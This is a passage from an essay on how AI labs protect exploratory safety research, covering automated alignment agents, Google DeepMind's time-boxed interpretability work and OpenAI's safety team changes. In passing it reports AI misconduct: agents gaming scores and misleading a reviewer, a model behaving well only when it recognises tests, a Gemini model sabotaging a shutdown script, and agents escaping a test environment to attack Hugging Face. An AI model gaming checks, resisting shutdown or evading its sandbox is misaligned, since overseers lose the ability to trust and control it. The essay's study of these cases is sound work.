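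Each failure had three to five tests. The score for each test was the fraction of the possible improvement achieved: (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score). *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a version of the paper with a different title, explains that the agents maximized the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that achieves 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 gets about 0.43, well below the ordinary average of 0.63, and a method that fails to improve one test gets zero. This discourages an agent from doing well on one easy test and ignoring the rest.

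The agents improved the scores for all ten failures. Models trained with their top methods also beat the untrained models on a test the agents never saw, and the methods chosen for further study worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better on almost every failure. These checks make it unlikely that the agents had only learned to pass particular tests.

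For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety and a published paper on a relevant failure. The recruits submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures and had up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The researchers acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The people got one attempt and never saw a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. The geometric mean probably increased the agents' lead, because the people couldn't revise an idea that failed one test. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception and the people 20 percent, but the second number is the average of the human proposals. The summary also puts Claude's best method 20 percent ahead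 of the best human one, which implies that the best person closed roughly 60 to 70 percent.

The difference in cost is harder to dispute. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid people $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight-hour day. The $960 excludes processor time for scoring and training. Training takes about 75 processor-hours for 150 attempts. Researchers temporarily reassigned to a launch could leave agents like these working for six weeks, provided the lab hasn't reassigned the processors too.

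A further test used a model closer to a commercial product. The weaker Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on only about 2,400 examples closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The experiment doesn't show that 2,400 examples can replace a lab's alignment work, because the early version had already received some alignment training and the scores cover only the ten chosen failures.

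A monitor read the records of all 1,601 attempts and confirmed that agents cheated in 39, or 2.4 percent. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same model to give random variation a chance to raise its score. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. None of the methods the paper reports came from cheating. The monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, and Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so one that tried harder might not be caught.

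All of this work depended on having a test score to improve. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to judge. Even without deliberate sabotage, agents could produce convincing research with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and a lab could wrongly believe it had made a system safe. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to these vaguer tasks. People would still have to choose the questions, build the tests and check the answers, so a lab that moves its staff onto a release can't expect agents to do everything those staff did.

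The agents also did little exploring in March's sense. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods used one published technique, and on power seeking, 95 percent used another family of known methods. Requiring more novelty improved the power-seeking results in the simulated conversations but worsened the sycophancy results. So far, agents are best at refining known methods against existing measures.

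Automated work could make exploratory research harder to protect, because it gives managers the quick, clear results that March found organizations favour. As a result, it could use up a lab's entire safety allocation, even if the lab provided all the compute it promised. Chen and colleagues also expect some failures to appear only after an agent has worked for days, so studying them may take many long runs instead of half-hour ones. A lab that wants such research done will have to reserve compute for it separately from its other safety work.

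## Protected working time and time-limited exploration

Reserved compute is of little use to researchers who have no time to design experiments and interpret the results. A lab can protect that time in three ways. It can give people a fixed share of the week for their own research. It can rotate them, so that they spend some months on release work and the next few on research. Or it can time-box an open question, which means giving them a fixed period to work on it and then holding a review to decide whether they continue.

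One day a week is fine for reading and thinking, but it slows down a series of experiments in which each depends on the result of the one before. Suppose a researcher can spend a fifth of her working year on exploration, and her experiments run overnight. If she gets only Fridays, ten such experiments take ten weeks. If she takes the same ten days as an uninterrupted block, she can run one a day and finish in two weeks.

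Launches also take time from the three arrangements in different ways. A manager can take a Friday for launch work without telling anyone, and nobody records the loss. Cutting a rotation short means calling a particular person back early, which colleagues will notice. A two-week period is short enough to fit between launches. In the earlier example of a lab with four launches a year, the full team had seven clear weeks at a time, enough for three such periods.

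Google's 20% time is the best-known example of setting aside a fixed share of the week, but it applied to engineers in general, and by 2013 former employees were saying it had ended in practice. Rotation is hard to identify from outside because a lab can describe any loan of staff as a rotation. For instance, interpretability researchers at Anthropic helped audit Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its launch, but this would be a rotation only if they were also guaranteed a return to research. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team has described its use of time-boxing in much more detail.

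### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

The team used to aim for complete reverse-engineering, working out everything a neural network has learned to do and how it does it. During 2025 it moved to "pragmatic interpretability", its term for choosing safety problems on which it can make measurable progress now and using whatever method works. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, and his colleagues explained the change that December in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

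Part of the reason was disappointment with sparse autoencoders, which the team spent much of 2024 on. These tools break a model's internal activity into many components, of which only a few are active at a time. Researchers hoped that each component would match a concept a person could recognise. They measured progress by how accurately the components rebuilt the original activity and how few of them it took. The scores improved, but nobody knew how much a better score mattered. Nanda (2025) said in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave just after publishing the post, that he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of that year.

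The team learned more about sparse autoencoders once it tried to use them for a specific task. It had predicted that a detector built on them would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Simpler methods worked better whenever researchers already knew which concept they were looking for. The autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as an internal signal of whether the model knows facts about the person or place in a question. The team cut back its work on them because it decided they weren't useful enough to justify so much of the field's effort.

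A result from Anthropic pointed the same way. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0 percent, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity on two contrasting prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user. They subtracted the difference while the model ran, and misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8 percent. They understood very little of what the model was doing, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this crude subtraction. (The subtraction could in principle cause misbehaviour as well as reveal it. Nanda and colleagues doubt that it did so here, but they think researchers should check.)

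Time also mattered, because the team wants its work to pay off within about ten years and especially values results within two to five, in case very capable systems arrive soon. When the podcast host Rob Wiblin interviewed Nanda in July 2025, he summarised Nanda's change of view as a move from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". In March's terms, this is a step from exploration towards exploitation, although in this case the researchers say they took it themselves.

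### How the team limits curiosity-led work

Each project needs what the team calls a North Star, an intermediate goal that would help make very capable AI safe, such as stopping models from acting differently when tested. Nobody can measure success on future models, so the team looks for a proxy task, a stand-in they can measure on today's models. The team starts a focused project with the proxy task and uses it to guide the work, but in an exploratory project they follow their curiosity and use the proxy task as a check at the end.

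Exploration starts in a "robustly useful setting", one that looks promising for several reasons, so the work keeps some value if one reason turns out to be wrong. Two examples are the long reasoning that recent models write before answering and real cases of deception by deployed models. The team leaves out toy models and very small language models because their quirks may not carry over to large ones. It also prefers settings that few people have studied, and new models keep creating more of these.

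Researchers then follow their curiosity for a period fixed in advance. The team aims for two weeks, which it admits is aggressive, and accepts that slow experiments need longer. Every few days, the researchers ask what they have found. At the end they review the work, ideally with someone who isn't on the project. If they still have no proxy task, they may extend the exploration once, for another fixed period, or move on.

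The final check can be a modest experiment in which a researcher predicts how a specific change to the model will affect its behaviour, then tries it. Showing that an internal component seems to represent awareness of tests counts for less than showing that an intervention based on that component changes how often the model resorts to blackmail.

In practice the time limit seems looser than this. Answering critics in the same post, the team describes it as a check-in after two weeks. Researchers can continue if they see signs of progress or have new ideas, or they can spend the next two weeks attacking the same hard problem in another way. The check-in is meant to ensure that someone decides to continue, since people otherwise tend to keep going for months by default.

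This fits one half of what Manso's model requires. A researcher who abandons an idea after two weeks has lost little, so she can try unlikely ones. But the HHMI biologists showed no advantage for three years, and a review every fortnight could easily end work of that kind. At Anthropic, for example, Jack Lindsey's team supervised a study of the nature of the "Assistant", the character a chatbot plays. The researchers tried things for a month or two without a clear goal before they found a pattern in the model's internal activity that seemed to correspond to this character. A two-week limit with one two-week extension would have given them at most four weeks, which might not have been enough. Nanda and colleagues, who describe the study, accept that Lindsey's team has good reasons to relax the limits: early access to new models and unusually good judgement about which leads to follow.

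### Reading the Gemini 3 Pro transcripts

The team followed a variant of this procedure when it studied the training of Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model released in late 2025. In this variant, researchers adopt a tentative proxy task, explore for a few days, and change the task if it isn't helping.

The team worked with transcripts from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. The transcripts looked promising because anything the model learned at that stage should show up somewhere in them. It was much less obvious what question they could answer, and the team found the work far less productive until it had a goal.

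The researchers tried two proxy tasks. They looked for strange behaviour in Gemini 3 Pro as a proxy for discovering it in future models, and for signs of test awareness in the transcripts as a proxy for learning whether reinforcement learning makes models aware of tests. They used language models to search the transcripts and found some test awareness, as well as passages that resembled frustration. In one passage, the model wrote "My trust in reality is fading". Google discussed the work briefly in the model's safety report.

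The search for strange behaviour succeeded. The finding about test awareness is weaker, because a model that shows this awareness during reinforcement learning may have acquired it in earlier training. The team says the obvious next step is to ask whether reinforcement learning rewarded the behaviour, and why.

The researchers studied the internals of the newest model, so their findings could go straight into a launch document. That probably makes such work easier to defend to a manager than a study of a toy network. It also gives researchers a reason to prefer questions that are useful for the next launch, even during the weeks set aside for exploration.

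### Problems that today's models don't show

A proxy task has to run on a model that exists, so the method favours problems that researchers can already see. A few days later, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), stressing that the views were his own. He expects very capable future systems to look very different from current ones, and argues that researchers can't tell when a safety method is about to stop working unless they understand why it works.

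A commenter on the DeepMind post gave a more concrete version. Researchers can often get a model to reveal a secret by writing the first words of its answer, such as "My secret plan is", and letting it continue. This works very well on today's models, but a more capable model might notice that it hadn't written those words. The commenter therefore thought researchers would learn more from a model deliberately made aware of the trick, even though such a model is artificial. They also warned that tests on the two kinds of model could favour opposite methods.

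The team expects the first truly dangerous systems to resemble current language models, at least if they arrive soon. If they turn out to be very different, almost all experimental safety research loses value, including that of the team's critics. The team also tells researchers to keep looking for flaws in their own proxies. A lie detector that catches a model only when it writes "I should lie now" will score perfectly on an easy test and miss strategic deception. In a reply to the commenter, one of the post's authors welcomed building an artificial model to test one specific thing researchers expect in future systems, but doubted that exploring freely inside such a model would lead to useful discoveries.

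The team would wait to study some problems. It thinks deception by models that reason in strings of numbers rather than readable words is extremely important, but it expects little from studying it now because nobody knows what those models will look like. This seems to be the weakest part of the reply, because waiting works only if researchers have enough time between when a problem becomes visible and when it becomes dangerous. A lab that releases a model every few months may not give them much.

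Gao also denies that the ambitious approach lacks feedback. Researchers can propose an explanation of one behaviour, switch off every part of the network that the explanation leaves out, and see whether the behaviour remains. All existing methods score zero on the strictest tests of this general kind, which leaves plenty of room for measurable progress. Nanda's team spent months improving a score from which it learned little, so it would want to know what a higher score allows researchers to do. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, report disagreement about this within their own team, and want part of the field to continue with it. That depends largely on managers at other companies, such as Anthropic, which has kept pursuing the ambitious goal.

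### Who controls the researchers' time

The two-week limit is the team's own working rule. It stops researchers from spending months on a dead end, but it doesn't protect them from a manager who wants them to work on a launch.

In the post, Nanda and colleagues consider whether they changed direction to prove themselves useful to Google, and say they have "a lot of autonomy" to pursue long-term impact as they see it. Employees are unlikely to say otherwise in public, but several safety researchers outside the big labs had argued for much the same approach, so a sincere change of mind is easy to believe. The new direction also suits Google, though, so it isn't evidence of what would happen if the team wanted something the company didn't.

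In the interview with Wiblin, Nanda described investigating why a Gemini model had sabotaged a script meant to shut it down. His manager thought the question was boring, but the team studied it anyway. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing its task, the resistance disappeared, and they ended the project there. The team could pursue a small project that its manager found uninteresting, but this example doesn't show whether it could do the same with a large project in the middle of a launch.

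### OpenAI's instruction to cut "side quests"

A company can also take time away from research by narrowing what counts as its main work. In December 2025, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said at a Fortune conference that the "code red" over ChatGPT a week earlier would force the company to "focus" (Fortune, 2025).

The following March, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told employees that the company was pausing all "side quests", according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). Peers' *OpenAI, Musk and Focus* gives a milder version, in which staff should "cut down on" side quests and concentrate on business customers. Sam Altman and Mark Chen, the research chief, were reviewing which projects to scale back, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly ditches its "side quests" strategy to focus on coding tools*.

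In August, Dent (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Altman himself had given the instruction, asking employees to cut back on side quests and focus on ChatGPT (*OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). According to the same report, OpenAI had closed the team that assesses catastrophic risks, but a spokesperson denied this to ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026).

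The side quests that reporters listed were mostly products. Tech Brew's *OpenAI's new main quest is an old one* (2026) named a social feed for generated videos, a web browser, shopping tools, a health service and consumer devices, among others, but no safety research. The cuts did affect some other research, as the news report *Kevin Weil and Bill Peebles exit OpenAI* includes OpenAI for Science, an internal group that built a platform meant to speed up scientific discovery.

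OpenAI was still pursuing research, and Altman evidently wanted more of the kind that improves its main models. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026) reports that he told TIME the company had fallen behind in research on pretraining, the long first stage of building a model.

None of these reports identifies an exploratory safety project that OpenAI stopped for being a side quest. The label's vagueness is still a danger, because a manager who has heard the instruction must decide whether it covers a study of deception in models that don't exist yet, and will find it easier to spare work that helps ChatGPT. A weekly research day would be especially vulnerable, since its purpose is to let people work on something else.

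### Researchers who left

Jerry Tworek, the research vice-president whose requests for staff and compute OpenAI refused, left in January 2026 after seven years at the company. In *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*, Criddle (2026) quotes him as saying he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI". (This is the same Financial Times article that The Irish Times carried, so it isn't a second source for the refusals.) His subject was continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without losing what it already knows. This research aims to make models more capable, so his account concerns exploratory research in general rather than safety research specifically.

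Andrea Vallone's departure is more closely related to safety. She led OpenAI's research on model policy and moved to Anthropic the same month. Two people familiar with her exit told Criddle that OpenAI had given her the "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. Vallone didn't respond to a request for comment, so the complaint is second-hand. It also concerned a product already on the market.

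Jan Leike's 2024 resignation statement is closer to exploratory safety research than either, but he complained about compute and did not say that launches had taken his researchers' time.

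## Dedicated safety teams at OpenAI, 2023 to 2026

Leike's researchers were better protected from release deadlines than if they had only had Fridays free for research, because research was their team's whole job. A launch manager who wants to borrow someone from a dedicated team has to ask its leader, who has good reason to refuse. The leader can also hire people to work on a question that will take years to answer, and judge them on their progress.

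None of this helps if the company cuts the team's budget or closes the team. Executives above the team leader make those decisions, so the team needs a senior sponsor who helps decide how the company divides up staff and compute. The companies that did best in O'Reilly and Tushman's study combined separate units with such sponsors. But a team that depends on one sponsor has little protection if that person leaves or loses influence.

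News reports often list four OpenAI teams together as safety teams, although they did different jobs. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work.)

| Team | Main job | Dates | Published size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Long-range technical research on controlling AI smarter than people | July 2023 to May 2024 | None |
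| AGI Readiness | Policy research and advice | Closed October 2024 | None |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting OpenAI's mission, though accounts conflict | September 2024 to early 2026 | Seven |
| Preparedness | Assessing whether models could cause catastrophic harm | From October 2023; present status disputed | None |

Another group, Safety Systems, worked on the safe deployment of models. OpenAI's head of trust and safety stepped down in July 2023, and the company gave up looking for a successor, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), which cites The Information. By December, OpenAI had replaced the trust and safety division with Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness. In principle, this arrangement suited exploratory research, because a launch could draw on the other two groups before needing anyone from Superalignment.

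### Superalignment, July 2023 to May 2024

Superalignment is the only one of the four that OpenAI clearly set up for exploratory safety research. In its founding announcement, OpenAI said the team would develop a way to train an automated alignment researcher, check that the result was aligned, and then test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them. OpenAI expected the team's priorities to "evolve substantially" and admitted it might not reach its goal in four years. A team with that much freedom can drop a failing approach without losing its purpose, as Manso's model requires.

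The company drew the new team's first members from its earlier alignment team and from other research groups. Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, co-led the team and was also a very strong sponsor of its work. When he withdrew after the failed attempt to remove Altman, his researchers lost both a leader and their best advocate.

OpenAI closed the team after about ten and a half months, or 22 percent of the planned 48. The HHMI biologists showed no advantage that early, so the team's output by then was little evidence of whether its research would eventually have worked.

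It is unclear whether the leaders' departures caused the closure. Sutskever and Leike left in the same week of May 2024. OpenAI said it was integrating their team's work more deeply with its research groups and had begun doing so "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Executives may have known that the two were leaving and planned around it, or the change may have helped to drive them out.

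Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about core priorities "for quite some time", while Sutskever expressed confidence that the company would build safe and beneficial AGI (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Departing executives usually say something gracious, so Sutskever's message is weak evidence that all was well. In his reply to Leike, Brockman claimed that OpenAI was willing to delay releases over safety concerns. That may be true, but Leike's complaint was about research on systems that didn't exist yet, not about releases.

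### The researchers who left in 2024

Leike went to Anthropic, and Sutskever started his own company. In August John Schulman, another co-founder and by then OpenAI's alignment lead, also joined Anthropic. In a post quoted by Fortune (2024), he wrote that he wanted to "deepen my focus on AI alignment" and return to hands-on technical work, and that he expected his old teams to thrive without him. He sounds more like a manager who missed research than one who left in protest, although it is striking that he thought he could focus better on alignment at a competitor. He stayed at Anthropic for about six months before joining a start-up founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer.

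Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left in April, estimated that OpenAI had employed about 30 people on AGI safety and that about 16 remained in August. He said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that people were "individually giving up" rather than leaving in a coordinated way. Besides Schulman and the two Superalignment leaders, the article names seven researchers who left: Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov.

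Kokotajlo's figures imply that OpenAI lost about 47 percent of its AGI safety staff within months. They are one former employee's estimate and cover the whole company, so they don't show the size of the Superalignment team. A spokesperson later told the magazine that OpenAI was proud of its safety record but gave no competing count. Kokotajlo also said he couldn't speak to everyone's reasons for leaving. The named departures are strong evidence of a substantial loss, even if his percentage is somewhat off.

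Some of the research continued after the team ended. Kokotajlo said that several people who stayed at OpenAI had moved to groups that let them pursue similar projects. At Anthropic, Leike and Kirchner have worked on the automated researchers described earlier. The field therefore lost less than OpenAI did. But researchers who change employers have to leave behind code, internal models and colleagues, and nobody outside the two companies can say how much work they had to repeat.

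### AGI Readiness, closed in October 2024

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, led a team that advised on whether the company and the rest of the world were prepared for AGI. His own subjects included the social effects of language models, the regulation of frontier AI and the governance of compute, according to ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI*. He resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at the company, and OpenAI closed the team.

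The team's economic researchers, led by Pamela Mishkin, moved to OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. The company divided the remaining staff among other teams. The economists may have benefited from the change, since they kept their subject and gained a senior executive whose job was economics.

Policy work can be exploratory too. A researcher who left after the closure told colleagues that OpenAI had supported work on neglected and slightly odd policy questions, such as whether digital systems could be sentient, and that there no longer seemed to be a place to continue it. This was a loss of open-ended policy work rather than technical safety research, so giving the alignment researchers more processors could not have replaced it.

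Brundage also said he left partly because of limits on what he could publish, according to the newsletter Obsolete. In his farewell he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. A team that advises on readiness will sometimes reach conclusions its employer doesn't want publicized. Its independence therefore depends heavily on permission to publish, which having its own leader doesn't guarantee.

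### Mission Alignment, September 2024 to early 2026

Altman announced on 25 September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead a new Mission Alignment team. Platformer described the team's purpose as promoting OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The team lasted about 16 months. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had transferred the team's seven employees to other teams and would make Achiam its "chief futurist".

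Other accounts suggest that Mission Alignment was a technical research group. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* calls Achiam the former head of the "Alignment team" and quotes a job listing about methods that help AI to "robustly follow human intent". The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment, while Gizmodo says only that it "seems to have been".

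The job listing, however, was for the Alignment team, which appears to be a different group from Mission Alignment. WIRED reported that Mia Glaese was OpenAI's head of alignment in July 2026, months after Mission Alignment had closed. Brundage also arranged for some of AGI Readiness's projects to move to Achiam's team when AGI Readiness closed. That policy work would have been an odd fit if Achiam's team had been Superalignment under another name.

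Platformer's description is therefore more likely to be right. Closing the team may have removed people whose job was to ask whether OpenAI was living up to its mission, but there's no good evidence that it ended a program of technical alignment research. Achiam resigned as chief futurist in early July 2026, about five months after OpenAI announced the title.

### Preparedness and the dispute over its closure

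OpenAI created its Preparedness team in October 2023 under MIT professor Aleksander Madry to track, forecast, and protect against catastrophic risks from its models. These risks included personalized persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and models that copy themselves and adapt without human help. The team was to measure dangerous capabilities and run internal red teaming, in which staff attack a model to find its weaknesses. It was also to write the policy for how OpenAI would respond to the results.

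Most of this is release work, because OpenAI needs the results to decide whether and how to launch a model. The exploratory part is designing tests for abilities that no model has yet. A team under pressure could easily put that off to run the existing tests.

Preparedness changed leaders quickly. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Madry to research on AI reasoning and replaced him with Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, with Tejal Patwardhan managing daily operations. Candela gave up the post in spring 2025 and became what he called "an intern" on a healthcare team. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role who was "empowered at all". If so, the team lost its sponsor as well as its leader when he was reassigned.

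In April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work, covering capabilities, evaluations and safety measures. Decisions about risk had moved to the Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee whose leadership rotated every year. Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the committee at the time, left OpenAI in July 2026, according to Axios.

The Financial Times report mentioned earlier dated the closure of Preparedness to the end of July 2026. It attracted a lot of attention because OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked the software company Hugging Face only weeks before. An OpenAI spokesperson denied the closure, saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." They said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all of whom reported to Saachi Jain,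 the head of safety.

OpenAI denied the Financial Times report, but both accounts describe senior staff who are each responsible for a particular risk, and neither suggests that OpenAI stopped assessing those risks. Constantin (2026) added the denial to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, an article based on the report, and noted that this division of responsibility was not in dispute. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report, and nobody appeared to have lost a job.

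Whether these people still form a team remains in dispute. Jain oversees all of OpenAI's safety systems, so the three leaders could all report to Jain without sharing a staff or purpose. In its statement, OpenAI didn't say whether anyone below Jain runs Preparedness full time, or whether Preparedness has its own budget and can hire, which would help settle the question. The Financial Times may have been describing the end of an arrangement that had been loosening since at least April 2025, while OpenAI may be using the old name for the people who still do the work.

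Constantin originally complained that no single team now "holds the whole picture". This matters for risks that cross the new boundaries between teams. Suppose a model is only fairly good at hacking but can improve its own software. The cyber specialists and the self-improvement specialists might each judge it manageable, although the combination is worse than either group expects. Someone, most obviously Jain, could still notice this, but it is no longer clear who is responsible for checking.

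### Why the closures shouldn't be added together

The Next Web lists the ends of Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment under the heading "a pattern of disbandments". The pattern is a good reason for caution for anyone considering leading a safety team at OpenAI, but the list would overstate how much exploratory safety research was lost. Only Superalignment had a charter for long-range technical research, and some of that research continued elsewhere. AGI Readiness did policy research, and Mission Alignment probably did little technical or policy research. Preparedness, which is not on the list, mostly supported launches and may still exist.

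The list is better evidence about whether teams outlast their leaders. Superalignment and AGI Readiness closed around the time their leaders resigned, and Mission Alignment closed as its leader took a new title. OpenAI did replace the head of Preparedness, but it had moved the first one elsewhere within a year. A researcher considering a four-year project on such a team would have to expect that the project might end when the team's leader left, and might reasonably choose a shorter one.

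### The reorganization of July 2026

Johannes Heidecke, who ran Safety Systems, told staff in July 2026 that he was leaving, a month before the mid-August departures that Axios grouped with his. OpenAI had just merged its safety and research organizations. Glaese became vice-president of research and safety, and Jain became interim head of Safety Systems under her. Glaese reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer (aidatumpoint, *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*).

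As part of his explanation, Chen told staff in a memo seen by WIRED that "the demands on safety continue to increase" because OpenAI was training models faster and its release cycles had become much shorter. He wanted safety staff to have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches.

Agarwal and Achiam left the same month as Heidecke, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left in August after less than a year. Axios cited a WIRED report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a "messy reorganization". Disruption like this can hurt a long project even if the final structure is good, because researchers have to explain their work to new managers and may have to argue for their compute again.

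### The case for embedded work and the case against it

The best argument for embedding safety researchers is that they can influence a model while there's still time to change it. A separate team that discovers a problem in a finished model has to ask for a delay. Someone who worked on the training could have raised the problem months earlier, when it was easier to fix. Companies that broke up dedicated teams have also argued that safety should be everyone's concern rather than an isolated group's.

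Chen also told the Financial Times, in remarks reproduced by Dataconomy, that joining research to real-world deployment "strengthens the company's science" through faster feedback and greater rigour. He was talking about research in general, but his argument resembles the Google DeepMind team's case for studying problems in current models.

Critics doubt that people inside the research organization can stand up to it. According to The Next Web, they worry that these people will lose their independence and their power to delay or block a product. They also argue that a dedicated team is more likely to get the resources it needs, because its leader can ask for them without having to put a product first. Superalignment fits this argument poorly, because it was a dedicated team with a famous leader and, by its members' account, still ran short of compute.

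Long-range questions raise a further problem, because a study can be worthwhile for the company but not for any single product group. Suppose, for illustration, that a study of how future models might hide their intentions would take ten person-months and later save five product groups four person-months each. The company would save 20 person-months through ten person-months of work, but a group that did the study itself would save only four, so no group leader has a reason to start it. A dedicated team has a reason to do such studies because they are part of its job.

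An executive above all five groups could also order the study. Glaese seems well placed to do this because she runs both research and safety, and a sponsor with authority over both might protect exploratory work better than an isolated team leader could. But she also has to meet the demands of faster releases. If she and Chen regularly approve projects that help no upcoming model, the critics' objection is much weaker. OpenAI publishes nothing that shows how often they do.

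Goldman says that some of the most effective ways to control today's language models came from people working on AGI safety. This supports Chen's view that safety research and products benefit from close contact, but it also suggests that researchers thinking about distant risks can produce useful methods that a product group focused only on its next model might not have looked for.

The two sides may be right about different kinds of work. Release work probably improves when safety staff join a model's development early. Exploratory research gets some better data from the same arrangement, but it also moves closer to the launches that compete for its staff. Chen's memo focused on launch decisions, so it is more reassuring about release work than about exploratory research.

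In November 2026 OpenAI also broke up its separate robotics team and moved the staff into general research and product groups, as Ryan reports in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*. The company had concluded that its general models could handle robotics without a separate organization. This makes it less likely that executives merged the safety teams because they were hostile to them in particular. It also means that a long-range safety group would be an exception to how OpenAI now prefers to organize research, and someone would have to keep defending it.

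### What continued, and what has changed since October 2026

OpenAI still has an Alignment team, which publishes technical work on an alignment research blog. Its continuing subjects include monitorability, or how well people can detect misbehaviour by watching what a model does and reading its reasoning. In October 2026, the company's research leaders said they invest "significant resources" in this and pointed to published studies and openly released tests, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The publications are evidence of continuing research, but "significant" does not indicate how much OpenAI invests.

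The statement was a response to the firing of safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during that investigation. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes a post in which he said the company told him, without giving details, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. OpenAI denies this and says its investigation found a breach of trust more serious than the three had described. Neither side has published evidence that would let an outsider tell which account is right.

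Whoever is right, OpenAI lost three people who were pushing for research it says it wants to continue. Their open letter urged the company to preserve monitorability and open discussion with outside researchers, and OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. Wang warned that colleagues who work closely with outside safety groups could now fear for their jobs. Embedded researchers may have this fear more than members of a dedicated team, because they have no safety leader between them and the managers they might criticize.

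Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to distance itself from METR, but so far it hasn't. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to place outside assessors within the company. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo will work there for four months with access to unreleased models, training data and OpenAI's researchers. Apollo can publish its conclusions, but OpenAI may remove confidential information, and anything learned from conversations with employees needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September.

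These outsiders have more independence from OpenAI's launch managers than any internal team could. But their first task is to check specific claims, such as whether training gave a model reasons to work covertly against its developers. That is closer to Preparedness's job than to Superalignment's.

OpenAI's announcements show a similar emphasis. Its *Safety* page listed nine items between 7 October and 9 November 2026, including safety documents for new models, protections for teenagers, a report on misuse, and a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads. An article on detecting misalignment in frontier models came closest to long-range research. None of the nine items announced a new team for exploratory work. However, company news pages favour finished products, so this is a poor measure of how much exploratory work OpenAI does.

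## Dedicated safety teams at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Superalignment lasted less than a year, but Google DeepMind says it has had an AGI safety team since 2016, and Anthropic's interpretability program dates from 2021. Anthropic has supported such long-range work by arguing for funding several kinds of safety research at once. Google DeepMind for years kept its long-range researchers out of most work on current models, though that has begun to change.

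### Anthropic's portfolio approach

Anthropic's 2023 statement sorts projects rather than people into capabilities, alignment capabilities and alignment science, so one team can have work in more than one category. Anthropic compared the two safety categories to opposing sides in a security exercise. Alignment capabilities researchers are the blue team, which develops training methods such as Constitutional AI, where a model learns from AI feedback based on written principles. Alignment science researchers are the red team, which looks for the limits of those methods.

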